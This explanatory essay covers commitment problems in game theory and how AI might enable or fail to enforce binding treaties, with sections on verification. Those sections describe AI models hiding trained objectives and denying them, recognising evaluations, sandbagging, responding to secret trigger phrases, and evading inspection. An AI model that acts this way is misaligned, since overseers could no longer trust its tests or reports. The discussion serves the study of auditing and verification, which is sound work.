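# Binding commitments enabled by AI, and how they could entrench political and economic arrangements

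## What a binding commitment is, and why promises fail without one

A person, company or state makes a commitment when it removes or penalises some of its own later options, so that its later conduct becomes fixed or at least predictable. People commit themselves when they sign a contract that a court will enforce, leave a deposit, or hand a decision to someone they cannot overrule. Economists and political scientists study commitments because many agreements that would benefit everyone are never made, because one party would later gain by breaking the agreement and the others know it. Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence to provide much stronger ways to make commitments. This could make agreements possible that now fail for lack of trust, but it could also lock in arrangements that later generations would want to change.

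People often use "commitment" for weaker things, such as intentions, promises and predictions. An intention is a state of mind, and its owner can change it without anyone noticing. A promise is a statement about one's own future conduct, and the speaker can still act otherwise after making it. A prediction is a belief about what somebody will do, and any onlooker can hold one. Suppose a borrower intends to repay a loan and says so, and the lender expects repayment. The borrower can still spend the money and disappear. Leaving the lender a watch worth more than the loan is a commitment, because disappearing would then cost the borrower more than repaying.

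### A trust game

Game theory describes such situations by the players, their choices and their payoffs. A payoff is what a player ends up with. Here it is money, but it can stand for anything the player cares about. Suppose A has 10 and can either keep it or give it to B, who can turn it into 30 and has promised to return 15.

| What happens | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the money | 10 | 0 |
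| A hands it over and B returns 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A hands it over and B keeps everything | 0 | 30 |

Once B holds the 30, returning 15 would cost B 15 and bring no benefit, so B will keep it all. A foresees this and keeps the 10, because B's promise is not credible. Promises and threats are credible when their makers will have a reason to carry them out, or no way to avoid doing so, when the time comes.

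That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If A alone switched, A would fall from 10 to 0. If B alone switched to an honest plan, nothing would change, because the money never reaches B. Honesty on both sides is not an equilibrium, since B could go from 15 to 30 by keeping everything. The players end up with 10 between them instead of 30, with B missing out on 15 and A on 5.

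Now let B lodge a deposit with a bank, on terms that B loses it unless A gets 15 back. Keeping everything brings B 30 minus the deposit, against 15 for paying. Any deposit above 15 therefore does the job, and each player ends with 15. A deposit of 10 would achieve nothing, because B could keep the 30, forfeit the 10 and still come out with 20. Uncertain punishment has to be heavier: if a court catches only half of all cheats, the fine must exceed 30. (There is nothing special about a return of 15. Any binding return between 10 and 30 leaves both better off than no deal.)

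A can sometimes do without a commitment. If A thinks that B will pay with probability *p*, handing over the money brings A 15*p* on average, which is more than 10 when *p* is above two thirds. Old friends often trust each other that much, partly because each may care about the other's good opinion as well as the money. Strangers and rival governments often don't, so they face a commitment problem, in which all sides would gain from an agreement but at least one would later profit from breaking it and cannot rule out doing so in advance.

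In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can become stronger by giving up options. An extra option does no harm to someone acting alone, who can ignore it, but it can harm someone dealing with others, because they act on what they expect that person to do. B's freedom to keep the 30 is worth nothing to B because it deters A from risking the 10. Schelling noted that company law counts being open to lawsuits among a corporation's privileges. This is a privilege because a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow.

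In one of his bargaining examples, a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than 16,000, and forfeits 5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then cost him over 21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept 16,000 or lose the sale. The commitment moves money from the seller to the buyer without creating new wealth, and threats work by the same logic.

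### The devices people already have

A commitment device is whatever makes a commitment hold. Most commitments that hold today rely on four kinds of device, each of which fails in some situations.

- Courts put the force of the state behind a contract. That requires a court stronger than either party and independent of both. No such court stands above states: the International Court of Justice needs their consent to hear a case and has no police to collect what it awards. A ruler who appoints the judges and commands the police obeys a judgment only by choice. A party that will soon be far stronger than its partner can sign today and defy the court later, if by then it can defy the state as well.
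- Deposits and hostages give the other side, or a third party, something that the committing party would hate to lose. Medieval kings handed over their sons. The hostage has to be worth more than the gain from cheating, and its holder has to be able to keep hold of it. States with their survival at stake have little of that value to offer. A ruler can seize back a deposit that sits within the realm, and a rising power may soon be able to do so abroad.
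- Reputation works when the parties expect to meet again. Suppose that A and B play their game repeatedly and that A never trusts B again after one betrayal. B can take 30 once or 15 in every round. Honesty pays if the chance of a further round is always at least one half. States and rulers rely on reputation more than on anything else, because it needs no higher authority. It fails when a single prize is very large or the last round is near, and a side that will soon be far stronger is close to its last round: before long it will not need anyone's trust.
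- Delegation hands the decision to somebody with different incentives or strict instructions. Governments tempted to print money before elections leave interest rates to an independent central bank. The arrangement lasts as long as the government cannot take the decision back, and a legislature that wrote the bank's statute can usually amend it. International organisations depend on their members for money and troops. A ruler can dismiss a delegate, and so can anyone who grows strong enough to ignore one.

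Except for reputation, these devices depend on someone the committing party cannot overpower. There may be no such person when the committing party holds supreme political power. The economist Daron Acemoglu built an argument on this in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that parties who can bargain without cost and write enforceable contracts will reach an efficient outcome, no matter who holds the rights at the start. Applied to politics, it would imply that societies choose efficient policies no matter who rules, because the losers from a bad policy could pay the ruler to drop it.

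Suppose a ruler earns 20 from trade monopolies that cost the subjects 100. The subjects could pay the ruler 50 to abolish the monopolies, and everyone would gain. But once they have paid, the ruler can bring the monopolies back, and no court can prevent this because the ruler controls the state that enforces contracts. The ruler might instead offer to step down in return for a pension, but the subjects could then stop paying it, since a ruler without power cannot make them pay. Acemoglu concludes that those who hold power cannot bind their own later use of it, and that this is why inefficient policies and institutions persist even where everybody can see a better bargain. Political scientists explain some wars in a similar way, arguing that a rising state cannot commit now to how it will act later.

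Rulers can still bind themselves to some degree. A ruler who gives subjects votes or arms hands over some of the power itself, and taking it back is harder than breaking a promise. How much such concessions bind varies from one state to another. The argument also has some experimental support. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a report on a laboratory experiment, found that more possibilities for commitment led to better social outcomes, even when only some players could commit themselves and when players had to redistribute political power before they could commit. Laboratory players can rely on the experimenter to enforce the rules, so the result supports the logic of the argument but does not measure how much it matters in real states.

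### Two cases from 2026

AI companies have run into the same problem with their safety promises. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It named levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and set out stricter safeguards for each. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 the company issued a new version without that pledge. An executive told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

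The old pledge removed few of Anthropic's options and was backed by little besides the company's reputation. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from inside the company on the day of the change, Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

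Anthropic (2026) gave its own reasons in its announcement: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements. To illustrate the last point, it cited a report from the research institute RAND that describes the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, adds an argument about collective action. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The document concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

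If Anthropic is right, its position differs from B's in the trust game, because B breaks a promise for gain, whereas a company that pauses alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. The old pledge did have some effect. Anthropic credits it with speeding up the safeguards that the company activated in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. But the company withdrew the most demanding part of the pledge before it was tested, so an outsider who had relied on that part would have lost it just as it began to matter.

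The new version relies on public goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself. The company had revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Nonbinding goals can still shape conduct. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one of them, an automated system for finding holes in its own safeguards, on 6 October, ahead of its target of 1 January 2027, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

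In late November the company slowed down after all. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the newest model, to improve security and alignment (making an AI system behave in accordance with human values and intentions). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases instead. Either would be costly for a company that had listed its shares on 19 November. But Anthropic has not made a binding commitment. The delay runs until January, and Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic will then decide for itself whether to extend it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls its measures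 voluntary and unilateral, hopes to formalise them over time, and outlines legislation that would apply to every developer. Legislation would provide an enforcer that Anthropic does not control, which the 2023 pledge lacked.

In the second case, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord is not a law, and Kumari notes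 in *US AI accord* that it does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

Officials and companies made the promises more definite on 3 December. According to the White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the January date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

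Dates help because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, so doing nothing hurts its reputation more. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the accord attaches no penalty to a missed date or a bad audit. A signatory that found a control too expensive in 2027 would be in roughly the same position as B after receiving the 30, apart from the embarrassment and the risk of Congress responding with a law.

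### What "commitment technology" means

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments of indefinite length, a possibility they call "commitment technology". For example, two nations could sign a treaty and verifiably restrict their automated armies to obey it, or a third party's "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement between two states. A single state could also irrevocably commit itself to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if doing so would hurt the state itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such agreements might persist even if both parties came to regret them, and they count commitment technology among the ways a group could lock in its values.

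MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper is about the period around artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI agents would carry out the commitments. These are programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own, for instance by browsing the web, running code or operating a computer. An agent's behaviour depends largely on its model weights, the numbers that training has set inside the model. Anyone who holds the file of weights can copy or alter them.

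Those copies explain much of the appeal, since a human guardian of a treaty ages and may take bribes or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that scriptures and constitutions last partly because people can store and copy them unchanged, and that AI might let a regime do the same with its loyal supporters. Parties could then delegate to an AI guardian where no human is reliable enough. This would work only if the AI is aligned well enough to do what the parties agreed and neither party can secretly swap its weights. MacAskill and Moorhouse present all this as something advanced AI could allow, and the examples above are hypothetical.

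Their examples combine several properties that can come apart.

- A commitment is binding if it changes what its maker has reason to do, or is able to do, when the time comes. B's deposit of 20 binds B in the trust game. A deposit of 10 does not, however solemnly B signs the papers.
- It is verifiable if the other party can check that it exists, covers what it claims to cover and cannot be quietly undone. A can ask the bank whether B's money is there and on what terms. A secret deposit would bind B just as tightly, and A would still keep the 10.
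- It is enforceable if somebody has the power to make the party perform or pay. A landlord with a court order can send bailiffs for the rent.
- It is irrevocable if its makers cannot undo it even when all of them wish to. The treaty that runs on after both states have come to regret it is such a case. B's deposit is not, because A and B can go to the bank together and ask for its release. Such a change with the consent of all who made the agreement is renegotiation.
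- An arrangement is entrenched if it is harder to change than it would be if present majorities, markets or balances of power decided. Amendments to the United States Constitution need the approval of three quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block a change that the other thirty-seven want.

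## How the other side can know that a commitment binds

B's deposit in the trust game works only because A can ask the bank about it. But banks make mistakes and borrowers forge bank letters, so the other side often can't observe a commitment perfectly. Game theorists disagree about how much of its value a commitment keeps in that case.

### When the other side sees badly

In one game, a leader moves first and a follower second, and each chooses S or C. The letters stand for the economists Heinrich von Stackelberg and Antoine Augustin Cournot, whose models of competing firms have this structure. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

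| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best by copying the leader's move. If the follower sees that move perfectly, the leader gets 5 from S and 4 from C, and so plays S. If the follower sees nothing, C gives the leader 1 more than S whatever the follower does, so both play C and get 4 each, which leaves the leader with 1 less than when the move is seen.

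Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a follower who gets a slightly unreliable report of the leader's move, say one that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, they will treat a report of C as a mistake and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play S. There is one in which the leader is certain to play C, because the follower will ignore any report of S, and a leader who tried S would get 3 instead of 4. With any chance of error, however small, C against C is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning those without randomising.

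The commitment in the trust game breaks down in the same way. If A were certain that B had made the deposit, A would dismiss a bank report of no deposit as a clerk's error and hand over the money anyway. B could then skip the deposit and keep the 30.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. Suppose the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to come from a leader who really played C and from a false report about a leader who played S. The follower expects 2.5 from either answer, and so is willing to answer C about half the time. That is just enough to remove the leader's gain from switching to C. The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost the full 5. With errors of 10 percent the figure is about 4.88, and with 25 percent it is 4.5.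 Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria for these same payoffs and found that the one with a high chance of S exists only while the report is right at least three quarters of the time. (It also reappears when reports are wrong at least three quarters of the time, since the follower can then read them backwards.) At accuracies in between, only C against C is left.

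Bagwell had noticed the mixed equilibria himself, so the dispute is about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one close to S. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) modelled how populations of players might learn over time and found that they typically ended up at C, even when errors were vanishingly rare. But in a laboratory experiment, most leaders were playing S by the last round. For *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for five rounds against changing opponents, with 20 leaders at each error rate. With 1 percent errors, 13 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10 percent errors, the number rose from 7 to 14.

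Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in games without coincidental ties in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the perfectly observed game survives small errors in observation. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of market games where this fails because the payoffs depend on prices that others set. *The Fragility of Commitment* considers a follower who must pay a small fee to observe the leader's action. In many standard games, the payoffs are then the same as if nobody could look, because a follower who is sure of the leader's action saves the fee, and a leader who expects no one to look stops choosing the action meant to influence the follower. Commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. For an AI treaty, it is safer to fix a schedule of inspections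 in advance, since a state that decides each time whether to pay for one will be tempted to skip it when relations are good.

In Huck and Müller's experiment, the errors came from numbered chips that students drew from an urn. A state that wants to cheat would try to cause the errors that suit it. If it can make a false commitment indistinguishable from a real one, the report carries no information, and the players are in the same position as if they could not observe commitments at all. A good verification tool therefore has to be hard to fool on purpose, which is a much stricter requirement than a low average error.

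### Contracts that outsiders cannot read

Delegation has the same weakness when the delegate's instructions are private. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that hiring an agent on terms outsiders cannot see does not commit the employer when everybody knows that some contract fully aligns the agent with the employer and that the two have the same attitudes to income and effort. Those conditions typically fail, however, and Katz showed that terms written only to motivate the agent or share risk can then commit the employer as a side effect.

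Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that visibly hiring an agent can make a commitment credible even when the agent's contract is private. In their example, one player offers another either 1 or 5 dollars out of 6, and if the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player acting for themselves would accept 1 dollar, so the first player offers 1. Now suppose the second player hires an agent who earns a fee only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. If the contract is public, the first player has to offer 5. If it is private, the first player may suspect that the agent would accept 1 dollar, and offer only that. But nobody would pay an agent to accept a dollar they could have accepted themselves, so the first player can infer from the hiring that the agent will refuse the low offer.

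They assume, however, that the employer and agent don't change the contract once the game has started. A secret side contract breaks that assumption. Suppose the public contract pays the agent 50 cents for refusing a low offer of 1 dollar. Once the first player makes that offer, the employer can secretly promise the agent 60 cents for accepting it. The employer then keeps 40 cents instead of owing 50, and the agent earns 10 cents more. A first player who expects this will offer 1 dollar regardless of the public contract. A state could do the same with an AI by showing its rival the official instructions and keeping a private override.

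### Four things to check

Suppose two neighbouring states each promise to put their military drones under an AI that will never send them across the border. Each state would need to be confident of four things about the other's system.

- Aims: the system has the agreed aims. It must refuse to cross the border in a real crisis as well as in a demonstration, including in situations that nobody thought to test.
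- Identity: it is the system actually running. The inspectors may have examined a loyal model while a different one flies the drones.
- Control: it controls the relevant means, and the state holds none outside it. A warehouse of drones with human pilots would make the promise empty.
- Tampering: nobody can alter it unnoticed. An engineer could change the weights after the inspectors leave, or simply redraw the border on the system's map.

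A failure on any one of these four points can make the commitment worthless. A state that is 90 percent sure of each, on independent grounds, can be only about 66 percent sure of all four. In the trust game, A needed to be slightly surer than that before handing over the money without a deposit.

### Checking the file and the machine

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. If somebody changes a single weight in the model, the fingerprint changes completely, and with a good formula nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The two states could record the fingerprints of each other's models on the day they sign. A match a year later shows that the weights are unchanged, but not that the model was trustworthy when they signed, because a model built to violate the agreement has a valid fingerprint too. A match also doesn't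 show that the file is the one running. The fingerprint covers only that file, so the model's instructions, the map, and the software that passes orders to the drones would need fingerprints of their own.

Remote attestation helps the other side check which software a machine is running. A secure processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The other side first sends a fresh random number, which has to appear in the signed reply, so that nobody can reuse an old reply. A valid signature shows that, after the request went out, a processor with that key reported loading that software. It does not show whether the reply came from the machine that commands the drones or from a different machine nearby that runs the promised software. The check also depends on the manufacturer being trustworthy and the key staying secret,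 while the inspected state has the chip in its own building and years to try to extract the key.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation produced the claimed result without revealing the secret numbers used in it. A state could publish the fingerprint of its model and then prove, without revealing the weights, that the model with that fingerprint refused to cross the border in 990 of 1,000 test cases. The other side doesn't have to trust the state's hardware, because a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing the mathematical check. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large models and fast decisions. The proof also covers only the calculation, so it doesn't show what the model would do in cases outside the test or whether the drones obey the model.

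### Guarantees built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which a sealed enclosure holds an AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor. All information and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can encrypt data, sign statements about what the chip has done, and combine those statements across many chips. One state could then prove to another that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about how it trained the model.

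*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes designs that put an AI chip and a "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure, either built into new chips or retrofitted to existing ones. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes its secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign anything. It can also burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The guarantee processor can report on whether rules are being followed and enforce them, for instance by refusing to continue a training run that exceeds a limit. The owner could set these rules alone, or a group of states could set them jointly. The processor could also require a regular update, say every three months, and block the chip if none arrives.

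Such a device would be good at confirming identity and preventing tampering. A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on particular approved chips and only with its safeguards attached. But an update that fixes a security hole can also add a new rule, so the commitment is only as firm as the procedure for approving updates. If one state can approve updates alone, its rival gains little assurance from the device.

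Control is a bigger problem, because the device reports only on the chips it sits on. Petrie and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that fitting drones with such chips could let their owner prove which limits it had programmed into them. They add that it would be very difficult to make sure nobody swaps out the chips when a conflict begins, which is when the commitment would matter.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is technically feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Others would still have to build it, and it would have to withstand attacks by governments. Anyone could audit the plans, which is meant to reassure all sides. States would still have to monitor the factories, because auditing the plans doesn't show whether the finished chips follow them.

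### Several layers at once

No single tool covers all four points, so a treaty would probably combine several. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to work out how states could combine them. They say inspectors need to check what a state declares, by confirming that it produced its models as it claims and that the models have the required properties. Inspectors also need to check that the state has left nothing out, by accounting for all the computing in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. The paper proposes six layers of verification, meant to be largely independent of each other.

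| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of what they ran, for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
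| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared work | Code or data built to fool the re-run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts contradict each other | Accomplices who lie well |
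| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Sensors that measure a data centre's power use can help reveal undeclared computing. If the centre draws enough power for 100 units of computing but the declared jobs add up to 80, the operator must explain the other 20. Both sides can then check whether the declared jobs were real by re-running a sample of them on a computer they both trust.

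Independent layers together catch more cheats than any one of them alone. In the trust game, a court that caught half of all cheats needed a fine above 30 to deter B. Three independent layers that each catch half would together catch seven cheats in eight, so a fine of just over 17 would be enough. The gain shrinks if several layers share a weakness, such as a supplier who made both the chips and the taps.

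Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could get around the layers on and around the chips until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The paper also covers only computing that uses thousands of AI chips over several months, partly to leave smaller activities alone. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a leading one, so a state could keep an undeclared model for its drones on too little hardware for the scheme to detect. It could also act outside the system with human pilots and old-fashioned missiles, which a scheme that monitors AI chips would not detect.

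### Checking what a system is aiming at

So far the tools have shown which model is running and what it has done. They don't show what it will do, because a model's aims are spread over billions of weights rather than written down in one place where an inspector could read them.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can find a deliberately hidden objective. The researchers trained a language model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned from invented research documents that reward models favour certain oddities in answers, and further training taught it to produce those oddities and to deny having any such objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three of them found it. Those three searched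 the training data, provoked the model into revealing the objective, and used interpretability tools, which look for patterns inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. The fourth team did not find the objective. It could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

The result is encouraging for auditors who get full access. But the researchers had planted one objective in one model, and the training data contained traces of it. A state hiding something from a rival would remove such traces first, and it would be unlikely to offer more access than the fourth team had. The result also can't show how often auditors would wrongly clear a model, which is the error that matters most for a treaty.

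Behavioural tests are less reliable if a model can recognise them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for human judges. Those models are now more than a year old. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but it is able to, so the drone AI could refuse to cross the border in every exercise and still cross it in a war.

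The deception may also come from the owner. A developer can train a model to underperform on evaluations, and Petrie and colleagues call making evaluations robust against this a very difficult open problem. Under the drone treaty, a state could train its model to look harmless when inspectors question it but to respond to a secret phrase.

Overseers can also read the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes reveals a bad plan. This evidence may be getting less reliable. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, became harder to monitor. If auditors can't rely on the reasoning, they depend more on behavioural tests, which the model may recognise, and on interpretability tools, which need the weights.

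Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that much better tools for understanding AI systems would be enough to show that a commitment binds. People who can explain a system's past decisions may still be unable to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation. She gives the example of a worm with 302 nerve cells, whose wiring researchers have mapped without being able to explain most of what it does. A jointly built AI with far more computing power might judge whether the other systems are honest, but she thinks this could cost more than the agreements are worth. She adds that even a fully readable system may have changed something in its surroundings before anyone inspected it, so knowing its aims would not settle the question of control.

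### The weakest check

Of the four, aims are the hardest to verify. Engineers know roughly what a full answer on identity and tampering would look like, but they lack secure chips and suppliers whom all sides trust. Control is harder, because a state has to show that it is hiding nothing. Even an incomplete count of its weapons is useful, though, because a state that can hide only ten drones is much less dangerous than one that can hide a thousand. For aims, nobody has a method that would give a reliable answer, even if the owner handed over everything. An audit can reveal a hidden objective, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. If one model commands the whole fleet, a single hidden exception could also undo the entire commitment at once.

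The parties can avoid part of this problem by keeping the commitment out of the learned model. A rule that drones shut down beyond certain coordinates can be a few lines of ordinary code, which both sides can read and test. The question about aims is then only whether the code matches the treaty, and control becomes the weakest point. This approach is limited to rules that a simple program can apply, which excludes a promise to use force only in self-defence, because somebody or something has to judge what counts as self-defence. Treaty-following AI would face this difficulty wherever the treaty's wording calls for interpretation.

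### Inspection and secrecy

Most states and companies would refuse the access that the best audits need. A rival with access to the weights could copy a model that was expensive to train. It could then test the copy for as long as it liked to find inputs that make the model fail, so a state that lets its neighbour inspect its drone AI thoroughly may help the neighbour learn to defeat it. Petrie and colleagues warn that extensive transparency between competing states could compromise national security and speed up the race by transferring technology.

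A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether the state complies, but Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find one that all major powers would trust, so they want a device to do this instead. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides guard physically. A state could bring its model there, the rival could bring its tests, and only the verdict would leave the building. This would keep the tests secret as well as the model, so the state couldn't train its model in advance to pass them.

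These methods suit narrow claims, such as "We used less than the agreed amount of computation." A device or a proof can show whether such a claim is true without revealing anything else. Secrecy is a greater obstacle to checking what a model is aiming at, which is already the weakest area of verification. That investigation is open-ended, because auditors follow up whatever looks odd, and they learn something about the model each time. Petrie and colleagues raise the possibility of using their devices to verify that nobody trained a model to cheat on its evaluations, but say that this would be very difficult to do while preserving privacy.

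Inspection can do harm even when it works. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. A chip that reports to a foreign inspector could also report to a secret police force, and better lie detectors for staff interviews would be useful to any dictator. Baker and colleagues would therefore confine checks to very large computing projects, vet and constrain the monitoring devices thoroughly, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. Each of these limits makes it less certain that a commitment binds. If the checks cover only the largest projects, a small undeclared system goes undetected, and a violator among the approving parties may be able to block the response.

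## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

In the trust game, only B could gain by cheating, so a deposit from B was enough to make the deal work. Under an arms treaty, both sides can often gain by cheating. A side that binds itself alone is then worse off than if it had done nothing, so each waits for the other to commit first.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of this situation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects must each decide whether to betray the other. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For the two neighbouring states, cooperating might mean keeping their drones away from the border, and defecting might mean massing them there. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

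| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Suppose A binds itself to cooperate no matter what B does. B's best reply is still to defect, because the commitment removes only A's temptation to do so. A then gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had without any commitment.

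A conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to, deals with both temptations. A binds itself to cooperate if B has made the same commitment, and to defect otherwise. B can now get 3 by making the same commitment and at most 1 by refusing. A takes no risk, because it will defect if B refuses.

Such promises need careful wording because they can easily become circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50 dollars. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players promise to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises by both defecting or by both cooperating. If one promises to match the other's choice and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their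 promises.

Their solution is to make each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action. They illustrate this with a divorcing couple who can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Each lawyer knows the other's type, so every pairing has exactly one outcome. With the payoffs above, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good for each spouse as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. If both hire one, they each get 3.

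### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can do the same job as the lawyers. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) had already described a game in which each player submits a program that will choose the player's action, and each program can read the text of the other. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by submitting a different one, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

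For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. The players can therefore cooperate in a single encounter without a court or a deposit, but they need to be sure that the submitted programs are the ones that will act. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because it is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect.

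The exact-copy program is brittle. It would defect against a version of itself with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment, as Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two states with separate engineering teams would not write identical programs by chance. They could agree on a program in advance, but if one side fixed a bug, cooperation would end until the other side installed the same fix. A list of acceptable programs would help a little, but someone would have to think of every acceptable program beforehand.

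### Cooperation by proof

A player cares about what the other program will do, and its exact wording matters only as evidence of that. A program can find out by running the other program, but this fails if both do it. A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on, so neither ever produces a decision.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

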